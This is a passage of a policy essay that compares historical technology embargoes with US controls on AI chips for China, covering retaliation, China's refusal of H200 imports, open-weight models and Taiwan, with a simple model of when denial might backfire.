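The Soviet Union started close behind the leaders in computing. Its first stored-program electronic computer began work in 1951, two years after Britain's, and was the first in continental Europe. Goodman (1979) recounts in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* that the country then fell behind, largely by choice. Soviet planners and generals wanted computers for scientific calculations and saw little need for them in office work, which was driving American sales. The armed forces could have had better machines sooner if they had pressed for them. The government also restricted its specialists' travel, which cut them off from Western colleagues who were willing to talk to them.

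By the late 1960s Soviet leaders wanted computers throughout the economy, and they decided to copy IBM's System/360. Announced in 1964, the System/360 was a family of computers that could all run the same programs, so a customer could move to a larger model without rewriting its software. The Soviet Union and its allies began a joint family called Ryad with the same instruction set, the basic commands that a processor can carry out, but their engineers designed their own circuits to execute those commands. If the copy was good enough, it would run IBM's programs, and the Soviet bloc would get software that had cost billions of dollars to write.

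The West had no practical way to withhold that software. IBM had thousands of customers around the world, much of the documentation was public, and several Eastern European countries had bought small IBM systems legally. Those purchases gave them the right to join IBM's main user group, where customers exchanged programs.

IBM's programs were much less useful than the planners had hoped. According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the lowest level of IBM's code depended on the speed of IBM's components, so Soviet engineers had to rewrite it. Western experts judged that adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them. The system commands stayed in English, and some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

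Copying the hardware was even harder. Soviet factories tried to reproduce a popular series of Texas Instruments chips from identical circuit diagrams, but ran into production problems and had to change the design. Soviet engineers used 12-layer circuit boards in one large model, probably because Western articles had praised such boards. American designers had found them too difficult to make and typically used no more than four layers.

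The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc's Ryad computers were about seven years behind Western computers in the mid-1970s. It expected that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models from the early 1970s. On those figures, the computers Soviet users had would have advanced as much in roughly thirteen years as Western computers did in about five.

The CIA's later assessment, *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), found that the United States led the Soviet Union by at least three years in internal memory, four to six in microprocessors and more than ten in the best disk drives. The CIA measured each lead by when the two countries first delivered comparable civilian products, and thought that counting volume and quality would add several more years. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected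 that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Low output also slowed Soviet learning, since American manufacturers found faults in their processes by making chips in huge numbers.

### How much of the lag the embargo caused

Most of the evidence points to the Soviet economy as the cause of the country's lag in computers. The CIA's 1985 assessment gave nine reasons for the lag, and the embargo was not among them. The reasons included production quotas, secrecy between institutes, and managers who gained nothing by taking risks. According to Goodman, planners judged a computer factory mainly by how many central processors it made, so managers neglected printers, disk drives and repairs. At one institute in Uzbekistan, an expensive Ryad computer ran for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen, in a room with no air conditioning.

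The most telling case is a complete plant that the Soviet Union legally bought from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, a kind of computer memory that withstands radiation. The company handed over the plant in December 1976, and had itself stopped making plated-wire memory that year. The plant could make 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million, under 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA's source blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals.

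Some evidence points the other way. Philip Hanson, a leading scholar of Soviet technology imports, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. The East German and Hungarian computer industries were much smaller than the Soviet one but in some ways more sophisticated, and Goodman thinks their closer contact with the West may be one of the main reasons. If so, isolation must have hurt the Soviet Union, though much of that isolation was self-imposed.

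Computer makers in Britain, France and West Germany also fell behind IBM, without any embargo. Businesses in those countries could buy American computers, so the weakness of their own manufacturers did them little harm. Soviet ministries couldn't buy American computers on any scale, although some sales went through. Time reported that the airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers in 1975 for about $5 million each. The embargo therefore probably harmed Soviet computer users more than Soviet computer designers.

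The two causes may also have strengthened each other, since an embargo on factory equipment does more harm to a country whose own factories can't replace it. Cappiello (2010), in a University of Maryland history thesis, argues that changes in Western controls produced changes in Soviet technology policy, and that the policies of both sides widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. If the causes did strengthen each other, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the lag was due to each.

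The embargo on the Soviet Union was aimed at its armed forces, but technology shortages there fell mostly on civilian industry, whatever the embargo contributed to them. In a 1983 estimate, which appears in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, American intelligence judged that the technology available for future Soviet weapons was about five years behind the West's and that the American lead had narrowed in nearly all key fields. Two years later the CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, and expected shortages elsewhere.

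### Three lessons about long embargoes

The most thorough comparison of CoCom with today's chip controls is *Hard Then, Harder Now*, by Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*. They draw three lessons: control lists grow, the target gets key technology anyway, and the partners quarrel.

They argue that lists grow because civilian technology has military uses, because presidents use controls to punish a rival for other things, and because politicians don't want to look weak. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its partners to restrict even ordinary personal computers. But CoCom's embargo list grew from 86 items in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958. It had 149 items in 1976. Item counts are a crude measure, since one entry can cover a single machine or a whole industry. Still, they fit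 a slightly different lesson, that lists grow in a crisis and shrink when trading partners push back.

Exceptions can also weaken an embargo list without shortening it. CoCom approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977. The United States, which wanted the strictest embargo, asked for about half of them, partly because it made most of the computers that Soviet customers wanted.

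The evidence for the second lesson is strong. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB officers were working to steal foreign technology. A senior CIA official said in 1982 that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75% of its militarily significant Western technology through intelligence operations. In the best-known violation of the embargo, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. American analysts discovered this in 1987.

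It is harder to say how much the thefts reduced the American lead. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Defense Department calculated that the thefts had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But in 1978 the head of the department's export control effort had put the lead in electronics at only two to five years. The two estimates may have measured different things, but together they leave it unclear whether the lead shrank at all.

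A state can also get around an embargo without obtaining as much of the technology as it needs. A handful of milling machines can make propellers for a whole fleet, but training and running AI models takes hundreds of thousands of chips. The restricted processors that Chinese military institutes still buy therefore do little to close a national gap in compute.

The third lesson is that allies may not cooperate. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington applied its sanctions to European companies that were supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to fulfil their contracts anyway. Violations also spread from one country to another. Toshiba refused Soviet requests until it learned that French companies were selling similar machines. These allies faced Soviet armies and did at most a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact. China is the largest trading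 partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so cooperation ought to be harder now.

Lind and Mastanduno conclude that controls may even speed up China's progress, because China can absorb the technology it obtains and the Soviet Union could not. The claim that controls may speed up China's progress needs evidence from China. If the Soviet economy would have failed to use Western technology anyway, the history of CoCom doesn't show how denial affects a rival that could have used it well.

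### Supercomputers for India

In the 1980s India wanted to buy an American Cray supercomputer. Washington feared that India would use a powerful model for nuclear weapons and missiles, so it allowed only a smaller one for weather forecasting. In 1988 the Indian government set up a computing centre, C-DAC, to build India's own supercomputers. C-DAC completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

India had avoided the hardest part of the problem, building very fast custom processors. A Cray used a few of these, while the PARAM 8000 linked many cheap processors called transputers, which came from a British company. Computer designers everywhere were moving toward linking many processors, so India could adopt this approach early without copying an older design.

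The denial led India to build a supercomputer and develop a group of experienced designers, but not an advanced chip industry. C-DAC's PARAM Siddhi-AI, from 2020, runs on Nvidia GPUs. India could build computers for three decades because it could still buy the processors, which the United States now restricts for China.

### Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers

In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying processors for Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer, and put the Chinese institutions behind it on the Entity List. In June 2016 another Chinese machine, the Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with about three times Tianhe-2's speed. It used only Chinese-designed processors and stayed at the top for two years.

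The TaihuLight is weak evidence that the ban backfired, though many people took it as proof. Designing a processor and building a machine around it takes years, and an earlier Sunway computer had already used Chinese processors in 2011. The ban can have done little more than raise the importance of a project that was nearly finished. The TaihuLight was also much less impressive on tests that depend on moving data than on the arithmetic test used for the ranking.

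Tianhe-2 is better evidence because it was the machine that lost its supplier. Its engineers replaced the missing Intel parts with a Chinese accelerator. The upgrade arrived about two years late, but it gave them a faster computer and a processor design of their own. Lind and Mastanduno report that the university behind Tianhe-2 also kept obtaining Intel's Xeon processors despite the ban, and they quote CSIS's Gregory Allen calling the ban "completely ineffective" against sales through shell companies.

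The 2015 ban covered finished processors for a few institutions. Chinese designers could still buy design software, and Chinese factories could still buy most foreign chipmaking machines. A supercomputer centre can also tolerate a low yield because it needs only tens of thousands of processors and can pay whatever they cost to make, whereas Huawei has to make well over a million AI chips a year.

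### Satellites and satellite navigation

In 1999, after American companies had given China technical advice about failed rocket launches, the United States began to regulate exports of commercial communications satellites as weapons. Even a foreign satellite needed American approval if it contained American parts. European manufacturers responded by designing satellites without such parts and advertising them as free of the rules. The United States relaxed the rules for most commercial satellites in 2014.

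American companies' share of the world satellite market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005, a loss that Lind and Mastanduno attribute to the restrictions. Some of the loss may have had other causes, since the telecoms crash came in the middle of the period and companies order so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can move the figure. But because the restrictions covered foreign products that contained American parts, they clearly gave foreign companies a reason to avoid those parts. Today's rules on chipmaking equipment cover foreign products on the same basis.

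The mere possibility of denial can lead states to build their own technology, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and could still withhold the service in a crisis. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that Europe built Galileo, China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, and stresses that even America's friends wanted an alternative. The threat of denial explains less about Russia's and China's decisions, because neither would have guided its missiles by an American signal anyway.

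### Encryption

Until the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could export software with short keys, which a well-equipped attacker could find by trying every possibility, but they needed special permission to export software with longer ones. Foreign programmers could write strong encryption themselves from published mathematics. The American program PGP spread around the world after its release in 1991. Software companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000.

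Woodward and Rogoyski call the controls a failure, which is right if the aim was to keep strong encryption from any government or criminal who wanted it. Those users needed only one copy, which they could duplicate for free. The controls may still have delayed everyday use of strong encryption, because most people use whatever their software comes with.

### Which conditions seem to matter

| Case | Target's home market | Target's skills | Other suppliers | Speed of the frontier | Could the target copy it? |
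|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet computers, 1950–1994 | Large, but run by planners | Strong science, weak factories | A few, through violations and exceptions | Very fast | Software yes, chips late and in small numbers |
| Indian supercomputers, 1980s–1990s | Small | Good designers, no advanced factories | A British chipmaker | Fast | The computer yes, the chips no |
| Intel processors for China, 2015 | A few state laboratories | Good designers | Chinese designers, shell companies | Fast | It had its own designs |
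| Satellites, 1999–2014 | Large | Growing | European manufacturers | Slow | Partly |
| Encryption, to 2000 | Worldwide | High | Many | Slow | Yes, at almost no cost |
| AI chips for China, 2026 | Very large | Good designers, weaker toolmakers | Very few | Very fast | Designs partly, the best machines not yet |

Most of the embargoes that failed quickly seem to have failed because the target had many alternative suppliers. Encryption had dozens of possible sources and satellites had several. China is in a much worse position today because ASML has no rival in EUV machines. A single breach of the embargo could change that, as it did with the milling machines, although EUV machines would still need years of servicing.

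Rapid technical progress helps the country imposing an embargo if the target copies existing designs. Soviet engineers spent seven years reproducing an IBM computer that IBM's customers were already replacing by the time the copy was finished. Encryption changed more slowly. A strong method from 1991 was still strong in 1999, so foreign users had to catch up only once. AI chips are improving quickly, as computers were. But rapid progress also creates new technical approaches, and India did well by adopting one. China's best chance of avoiding the Soviet lag is probably a different approach to AI hardware, such as Huawei's stacked transistors or its very large networks of weaker processors, if they work.

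China benefits from its market size and skills. The Soviet Union had excellent scientists but made too few chips to learn how to make them well. Chinese factories have enormous orders, and their customers complain and switch suppliers when they can. China also sells to the rest of the world and can retaliate by withholding minerals. None of the earlier targets had all of these advantages, so the Soviet lag is a poor forecast of China's.

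Some parts of the AI industry are easier to copy than others. A chip design is information that a spy can steal. The skill of making the chip is spread across thousands of engineers and suppliers, and the Japanese memory plant shows that even a complete factory may be worth little without them. A trained AI model is much more like encryption software, because anyone who has its weights can copy them for free. A government that keeps advanced chips from a rival may therefore still be unable to keep it from getting AI models that others have trained on them.

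These comparisons can only suggest explanations. With five past cases and five conditions, almost any theory can be made to fit. The cases also overlap, since China was the main target of both the satellite rules and the 2015 ban.

The well-known cases are also not a random sample. People remember the PARAM and the TaihuLight because someone built an impressive machine after a refusal. When a refusal works, a laboratory gives up or settles for less, and usually produces nothing that people would remember. To get a fair sample, researchers would have to start from the licence applications that governments refused, including the thousands nobody has written about, and find out what each buyer did next. Many of those records are secret, and CoCom didn't even publish its lists.

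## How denial changes a rival government's choices

The Soviet Union had few ways to punish the West for its embargo, but China has many because other countries depend on it for minerals and manufactured goods. China's government can also turn down chips that Washington is willing to sell, decide who gets scarce chips, and reconsider its plans for Taiwan and for cooperation on AI. These decisions are harder to trace to a particular restriction than a fall in imports, because Beijing seldom explains them and usually has several reasons for them.

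### Retaliation with rare earths

China refines about 91% of the world's magnet rare earths and makes 94% of the world's permanent magnets, according to International Energy Agency figures in *From “Apprentice” to Practitioner* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers need these magnets and can't quickly find other suppliers, so Beijing can disrupt foreign factories within weeks by delaying export licences.

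China created most of its legal powers to retaliate against export controls after 2018. Its Export Control Law of 2020 closely follows the American system, and Article 48 authorises "reciprocal measures" against countries that abuse export controls to harm China. In July 2023 the government announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips. It announced the same requirement for graphite that October, the same month BIS tightened its chip rules. China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, the same month as the American ban on high-bandwidth memory.

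The disputes of 2025 went further and changed American chip policy. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes three rounds.

| Date | What came first | China's response | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | President Trump's tariffs | Licences for several rare earths, which immediately slowed exports | No settlement until June |
| May 2025 | American guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips | A complete halt to rare-earth exports, to all countries | Washington restricted chip-design software and ethane, then both sides backed down in June |
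| September–October 2025 | An American rule extending export controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies | Rare-earth rules that also covered foreign goods containing Chinese material | Both sides suspended their new rules for a year |

In the June deal, Washington lifted its latest restrictions, allowed licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and at least implicitly promised not to issue new export controls on China. CSIS found that after the autumn truce, American officials in effect stopped taking export control actions that might affect China. The rule on remote access ended that pause in November 2026. Retaliation therefore gained China some chips and perhaps a year without major new restrictions.

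Rare earths were probably not the only reason Washington gave way. Some American officials wanted to sell China chips anyway to keep it dependent. The later decision to license H200 sales followed a summit with President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune. The rule on subsidiaries is the clearest case of successful retaliation, because each government suspended its measure in return for the other doing the same.

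It is less clear how far chip denial caused the retaliation. China imposed the April restrictions in response to tariffs. Irekvist Rehn (2026), in *Technology as leverage*, argues that China's export controls come from a long-standing strategy of building national power through technology rather than a short-term reaction to American measures. China was restricting rare-earth exports long before the United States restricted AI chips. But Irekvist Rehn also notes that the American bans on Huawei and ZTE made Beijing's push for technology more urgent, and that in 2020 Xi called for a stronger deterrent against foreign supply cut-offs. China would probably have acquired its export-control powers anyway, but the American restrictions gave it reasons to develop them faster and occasions to use them.

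China's lists of restricted foreign companies have also grown. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, counted more than 50 additions to the Unreliable Entity List in 2025, up from four in 2024. The government can ban companies on this list from trading with China. Entries on its separate export control and watch lists rose from 39 in January 2026 to 136 in June, according to the consultancy Sinolytics.

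Most of the growth in China's lists in 2026 had little to do with chips. Of the 97 entries added by June, 80 were Japanese companies, which China had never listed before that year. Beijing was punishing Japan for remarks its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, made about Taiwan in November 2025. At 136 entries in June, the Chinese lists were also still short by American standards. BIS added 264 Chinese companies to its Entity List in 2024 alone.

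The dispute with Japan shows that a government can use such powers in disputes unrelated to the ones that prompted them. In the first two months of the restrictions, Chinese exports of controlled products to Japan fell by 43% and rare-earth shipments by 78%, CSIS reports. Japan is one of the few countries whose toolmakers Washington needs for chip denial to work. If Tokyo concludes that disputes with Beijing are too damaging, it may be less willing to join the next round of chip restrictions.

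Each time Beijing uses its leverage over rare earths, it gives foreign buyers a reason to find other suppliers, just as chip denial does for Chinese buyers. RSIS calls this leverage "self-eroding". But the erosion can be very slow, since Beijing could still win concessions with rare earths 15 years after its 2010 restrictions.

### Refusing chips that Washington allows

After being denied advanced American chips, China discouraged its companies from buying them even when the United States eased its restrictions. Washington began considering H200 licences case by case in January 2026 and approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. According to CSIS, Beijing encouraged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning a cap on imports. The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Beat Expectations Again but the China Question Still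 Looms* reports that Beijing also moved to block a gaming chip Nvidia had designed for China. In mid-July the American commerce official Jeffrey Kessler said that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

By then Beijing had started to relent. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they needed and why (The Straits Times, 2026, *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says*). The total might be below 200,000, which is less than half of what Chinese companies had requested (Zafar, 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*). ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 each in August (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*). Their American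 licences reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips each, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

By refusing the chips, China could give up a great deal of computing power in the short run. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people familiar with the matter for the estimate that 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the stock would have about seven times the computing power of Huawei's big data centre in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's whole output for 2026 is about 1.5 million Ascend chips, each roughly half to three-quarters as fast as an H100. The chips in Hong Kong would therefore have between half and four-fifths of that output's computing power.

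But the figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and had reported no H200 revenue from China in an earlier quarter. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but H200s sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, or the stock is much smaller than reported. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the chips to China and hasn't explained why.

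Beijing is refusing H200s because Washington can withdraw permission to sell them at any time. A laboratory that had built its software around H200s would then have to rebuild it, and Chinese chipmakers would have lost customers in the meantime. Officials also have cybersecurity concerns about American chips. Refusal does little for Huawei's sales today, since Huawei already sells everything it can make. The policy makes more sense as preparation for later years, when Chinese factories will have more chips to sell and more programmers will know Huawei's software.

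The rules of July 2026 were a compromise between the two aims. According to the Korean report *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026), companies could use H200s only for training and had to use Chinese chips for inference (running a finished model for its users). Chinese chips are already good enough for much inference, so the rules protected their market there and relaxed the ban for training, where they fell short. Analysts interviewed for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said Beijing wanted to ease a temporary bottleneck in training while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

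American denial very probably contributed to the refusal, because Chinese officials had little success in turning companies away from better foreign chips before Washington blocked sales of some of those chips. The refusal also complicates any estimate of what the American policy achieves, because part of China's chip shortage since early 2026 has been Beijing's own choice, although it might not have chosen this without the earlier bans.

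### Publishing model weights

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) argues that American restrictions may have encouraged Chinese laboratories to publish their models' weights. A company that fears losing foreign chips or services has more use for open models, which it can modify and run on its own machines. Publishing also lets other developers improve a model. In every size class that the researchers examined, other developers' best adaptations of a published model repeatedly matched or beat the original.

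A laboratory with too few chips has another reason to publish its model's weights, because foreign data centres can then serve the model to users. The laboratory gives up some revenue by doing so.

Jin and colleagues looked for an effect by counting "forks", the copies programmers make of a software project to change it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for language-model projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly restricted compute. After the October 2022 controls, Chinese research also shifted towards ways of saving compute, such as compressing models.

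The increase of 0.143 amounts to one extra fork a week for every seven projects. It shows that programmers took more interest in open models when access to foreign technology became less certain, but it doesn't explain why laboratories decide to publish them, because a fork is a programmer's decision to copy a project. Interest in Chinese open models was also growing quickly for other reasons, including the release of some very good ones. Jin and colleagues describe an association and don't say that the restrictions caused it.

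Companies can have commercial reasons to give away their models' weights even without a chip shortage. A company whose model is a few months behind the best can't charge much for access, but it can attract attention and developers by releasing the weights for free. Google used a similar strategy to spread Android. Meta published the weights of its Llama models even though it could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. The Chinese government was also promoting open and collaborative innovation as early as 2015, years before the chip controls, and the US government had supported open-source AI too.

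The two explanations lead to different predictions. If Chinese laboratories publish their models because chips are scarce, they should publish less once they have enough chips, even if their models are still behind. If they publish for commercial reasons, they should stop publishing their best models once they take the lead, even if chips are still scarce. Neither has happened yet. Government support may make the predictions harder to test, because Xi publicly called for more open-source development in 2026, and a Chinese company may now find it awkward to withdraw its models.

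For now, it seems likely that denial made releasing models openly somewhat more attractive to companies that already had good reasons to do it. Jin and colleagues report that American researchers use Chinese open models at about the same rate as Chinese researchers do, so a policy meant to hold back Chinese AI may have helped spread it abroad.

### Who gets the scarce chips

When chips are scarce, a government can leave their distribution to the market or reserve some for users it cares about. This choice strongly affects how much a ban aimed at the armed forces limits their computing power. Suppose a country wants 100 units of compute, including two for its military. If a ban cuts the supply to 50 units and the government serves the military first, the military still gets its two units and everyone else gets 48 instead of 98. The ban would directly reduce the military's compute only if it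 cut the total supply below two units.

There is almost no public evidence about whether China does this. The H200 rules show that Beijing is willing to direct chips to particular companies and uses, and that in July 2026 it gave priority to training at large AI companies. They contain no information about the armed forces, which would have little reason to reveal their needs in an import application. CSIS states that the controls slowed advanced military simulations in the short run, but gives no figures. The CIA found that the most important Soviet military projects had enough computers and that the shortages were elsewhere.

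A military can still suffer indirectly if it depends on models from commercial laboratories. A shortage that delays the best Chinese model by six months also delays any weapon or planning system built on it. Denial may therefore do most of its immediate harm to China's civilian companies and affect the armed forces later, by an amount nobody outside China can measure.

### Taiwan

Chip denial might also affect whether China goes to war over Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. There are serious arguments on both sides but very little evidence for either. The arguments depend on how Chinese leaders would weigh a war, which outsiders can't observe, and no past case is similar enough to settle the question.

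One argument is that denial reduces what Beijing would lose by invading Taiwan. An invasion would probably stop production at TSMC, because fighting could damage the factories and they can't run for long without foreign machines, parts and engineers. That would hurt China if it relied on TSMC for its best chips, but less if Washington had already cut it off. China might even gain relative to the United States, since Nvidia would lose the factories that make its leading products while SMIC could keep working.

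That argument assumes that denial is more complete than it is. TSMC makes nearly all the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle, rent or import under licence, and China also buys many ordinary Taiwanese chips that the controls don't cover. A war would bring sanctions, blocked shipping and a collapse in trade, and the loss of AI chips might be minor by comparison. The argument will become stronger if China replaces TSMC's chips with its own while the United States still depends on them.

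The case for deterrence is that a country with less compute will have a weaker military. Its analysts would process less intelligence, its weapons designers would run fewer simulations, and its drones and planning systems would use worse models. Chinese leaders would be less likely to attack Taiwan if they doubted they would win. But an invasion also depends on ships, missiles, aircraft and trained crews, and no one knows how much difference AI would make. If China meets its military's compute needs first, the deterrent effect could be small for years.

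Chinese leaders have a reason to wait if they expect their factories to catch up. If they think denial will leave them further behind every year, they have a reason to act before the gap grows, so a policy that weakened the Chinese armed forces by 2035 could still make war more likely in 2029.

Japan's attack on American and European territories in December 1941 is a well-known example of the dangers of denial. The United States had cut off Japan's oil a few months earlier, and Japanese leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies before Japan's reserves ran out. China's position is less desperate because AI chips aren't used up like oil and keep working for years after the last delivery. Japan could also hope to use the oilfields it captured, but China would be unlikely to get much from a captured TSMC factory without Dutch engineers to service its machines.

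The link between export controls and Taiwan that is easiest to document is China's use of its own controls to punish Japan for comments on Taiwan and European organisations for arms sales to the island. Irekvist Rehn expects that China could impose more aggressive controls in a crisis over Taiwan, and that these would immediately disrupt Western supply chains. If American chip denial sped up China's development of these controls, it has made a confrontation over Taiwan more damaging for the countries that might come to the island's aid.

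### Agreements on AI risk

Both governments say they worry about some dangers of advanced AI, such as machines making decisions in a war. Denial could make an agreement on these dangers harder to reach. Beijing has reason to suspect that an American proposal to limit AI training is another way to keep China behind, particularly if the limit would freeze the present gap. Agreements that require inspections need even more trust, because inspectors might learn things that help Washington write its next chip rule.

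Denial could also help by giving Washington something to trade. China reportedly wants looser restrictions on high-bandwidth memory, and an American president could offer this in return for safety commitments. But the offer will have value only if China wants the product and believes that the United States will keep supplying it. Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that it places little value on access to slightly outdated chips. Any offer will also lose value as Chinese factories learn to make substitutes, so a government that plans to trade its restrictions for an agreement shouldn't wait too long.

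So far, Washington has traded its restrictions for things other than AI concessions. In June 2025, it allowed H20 sales in return for rare earths. CSIS warns that such bargains damage the credibility of American controls, because allies fear that Washington will reverse course after they join. The same doubt would apply to an AI agreement. Having seen Washington trade its security rules for minerals, Beijing may also restrict minerals again instead of making concessions on AI.

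Denial and talks can coexist. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two sides also agreed to discuss notifying each other of AI incidents, but signed nothing binding (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

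Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and reportedly agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance reports that Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

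The new restrictions didn't stop Xi from meeting Trump or agreeing to general principles. They may have mattered little because the principles didn't require either side to give anything up. Distrust would be a much greater obstacle to an agreement that required each country to limit its largest training runs and let the other check. The two governments would need to know where the chips are, which becomes harder for Washington as China replaces Nvidia's chips with ones that leave no American sales records.

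## Why the net long-run effect remains uncertain

Chip denial quickly reduces a rival's computing power, but the rival may later regain some if its own factories grow faster than they would have otherwise. The net effect depends on the crossover date, if there is one, after which the rival has more capability than it would have had without the denial. Nobody can observe that date directly, because nobody can observe how the rival would have developed without the denial. An example with invented numbers shows how much the date can vary.

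### An early loss and a later gain

Suppose a country imports 40 units of chips a year and makes 5, where a unit is a fixed amount of computing power. Without denial, its imports stay at 40 and its own output grows 20% a year. After t years its annual supply is

40 + 5 × 1.2^t

With denial it imports nothing, and its own output grows at a faster rate g:

5 × (1 + g)^t

Setting the two equal and dividing by 5 gives

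(1 + g)^t − 1.2^t = 8

At 60% growth, 1.6^5 is about 10.49 and 1.2^5 is about 2.49. The difference is 8.00, so the denied country catches up after almost exactly five years, when it has about 52 units a year on either path.

| Growth of domestic output under denial | Annual supply overtakes after | Total supply since the ban overtakes in |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.0 years | Year 8 |
| 40% | 7.3 years | Year 11 |
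| 25% | 13.2 years | Year 19 |
| 20% or less | Never | Never |

The last column accounts for the chips the country went without. Even at 60% growth, the country receives 118 fewer units over the first five years than it would have without the ban. Old chips lose value quickly, so the real recovery date probably falls between the dates in the two columns.

The faster growth also has to last. If output grows 60% a year for only two years and then falls back to 20%, the country overtakes after nearly 13 years instead of five.

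### How small changes in growth reverse the result

The example's least realistic assumption is probably that imports would have stayed flat. Each year, the world has been adding AI computing capacity about 2.5 times as fast as the year before. If the lost imports would have grown 20% a year, the three crossover dates move to about 8, 14 and 54 years. At 60% a year, the lost imports would always be eight times as large as domestic output on the fastest denied path, so the crossover would never happen.

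Some evidence supports that last case. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis of company roadmaps projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If Chinese buyers had kept a constant share of Nvidia's sales, their imports would now be growing much faster than Huawei's output. But they might not have kept that share, since Chinese companies have less money than American ones and Beijing might have discouraged the purchases anyway.

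Domestic growth without denial is just as hard to estimate. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) argues that without the controls, SMIC would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 and probably bought many more, with extra money from Beijing. SMIC might then have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. In that case Chinese output could have grown faster without the controls, and China would have no later gain from them to offset its early loss. The article adds that Western chipmakers would probably have invested less if they had expected SMIC to cut into their profits, so the controls may have changed capacity outside China too.

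A technical breakthrough could instead bring the crossover date forward suddenly. CSIS has warned that China's subsidised research could produce technologies that leapfrog the current state of the art. Forecasters could not predict such a jump from past growth rates.

In the example, a difference of five percentage points in growth determines whether a crossover happens after 13 years or never. Estimates of Chinese output are much less precise than that. AI Frontiers cites testimony by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for the year. Part of the difference may come from chips that Huawei built around TSMC's silicon. If output three years earlier was the same in both accounts, growth of 25% a year under the lower figure would mean growth of 98% a year under the higher one. Analysts also need to know how fast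 output would have grown without the ban. They can't observe that rate, and small differences in it determine whether denial eventually leaves the rival weaker or stronger.

### When a lead would matter most

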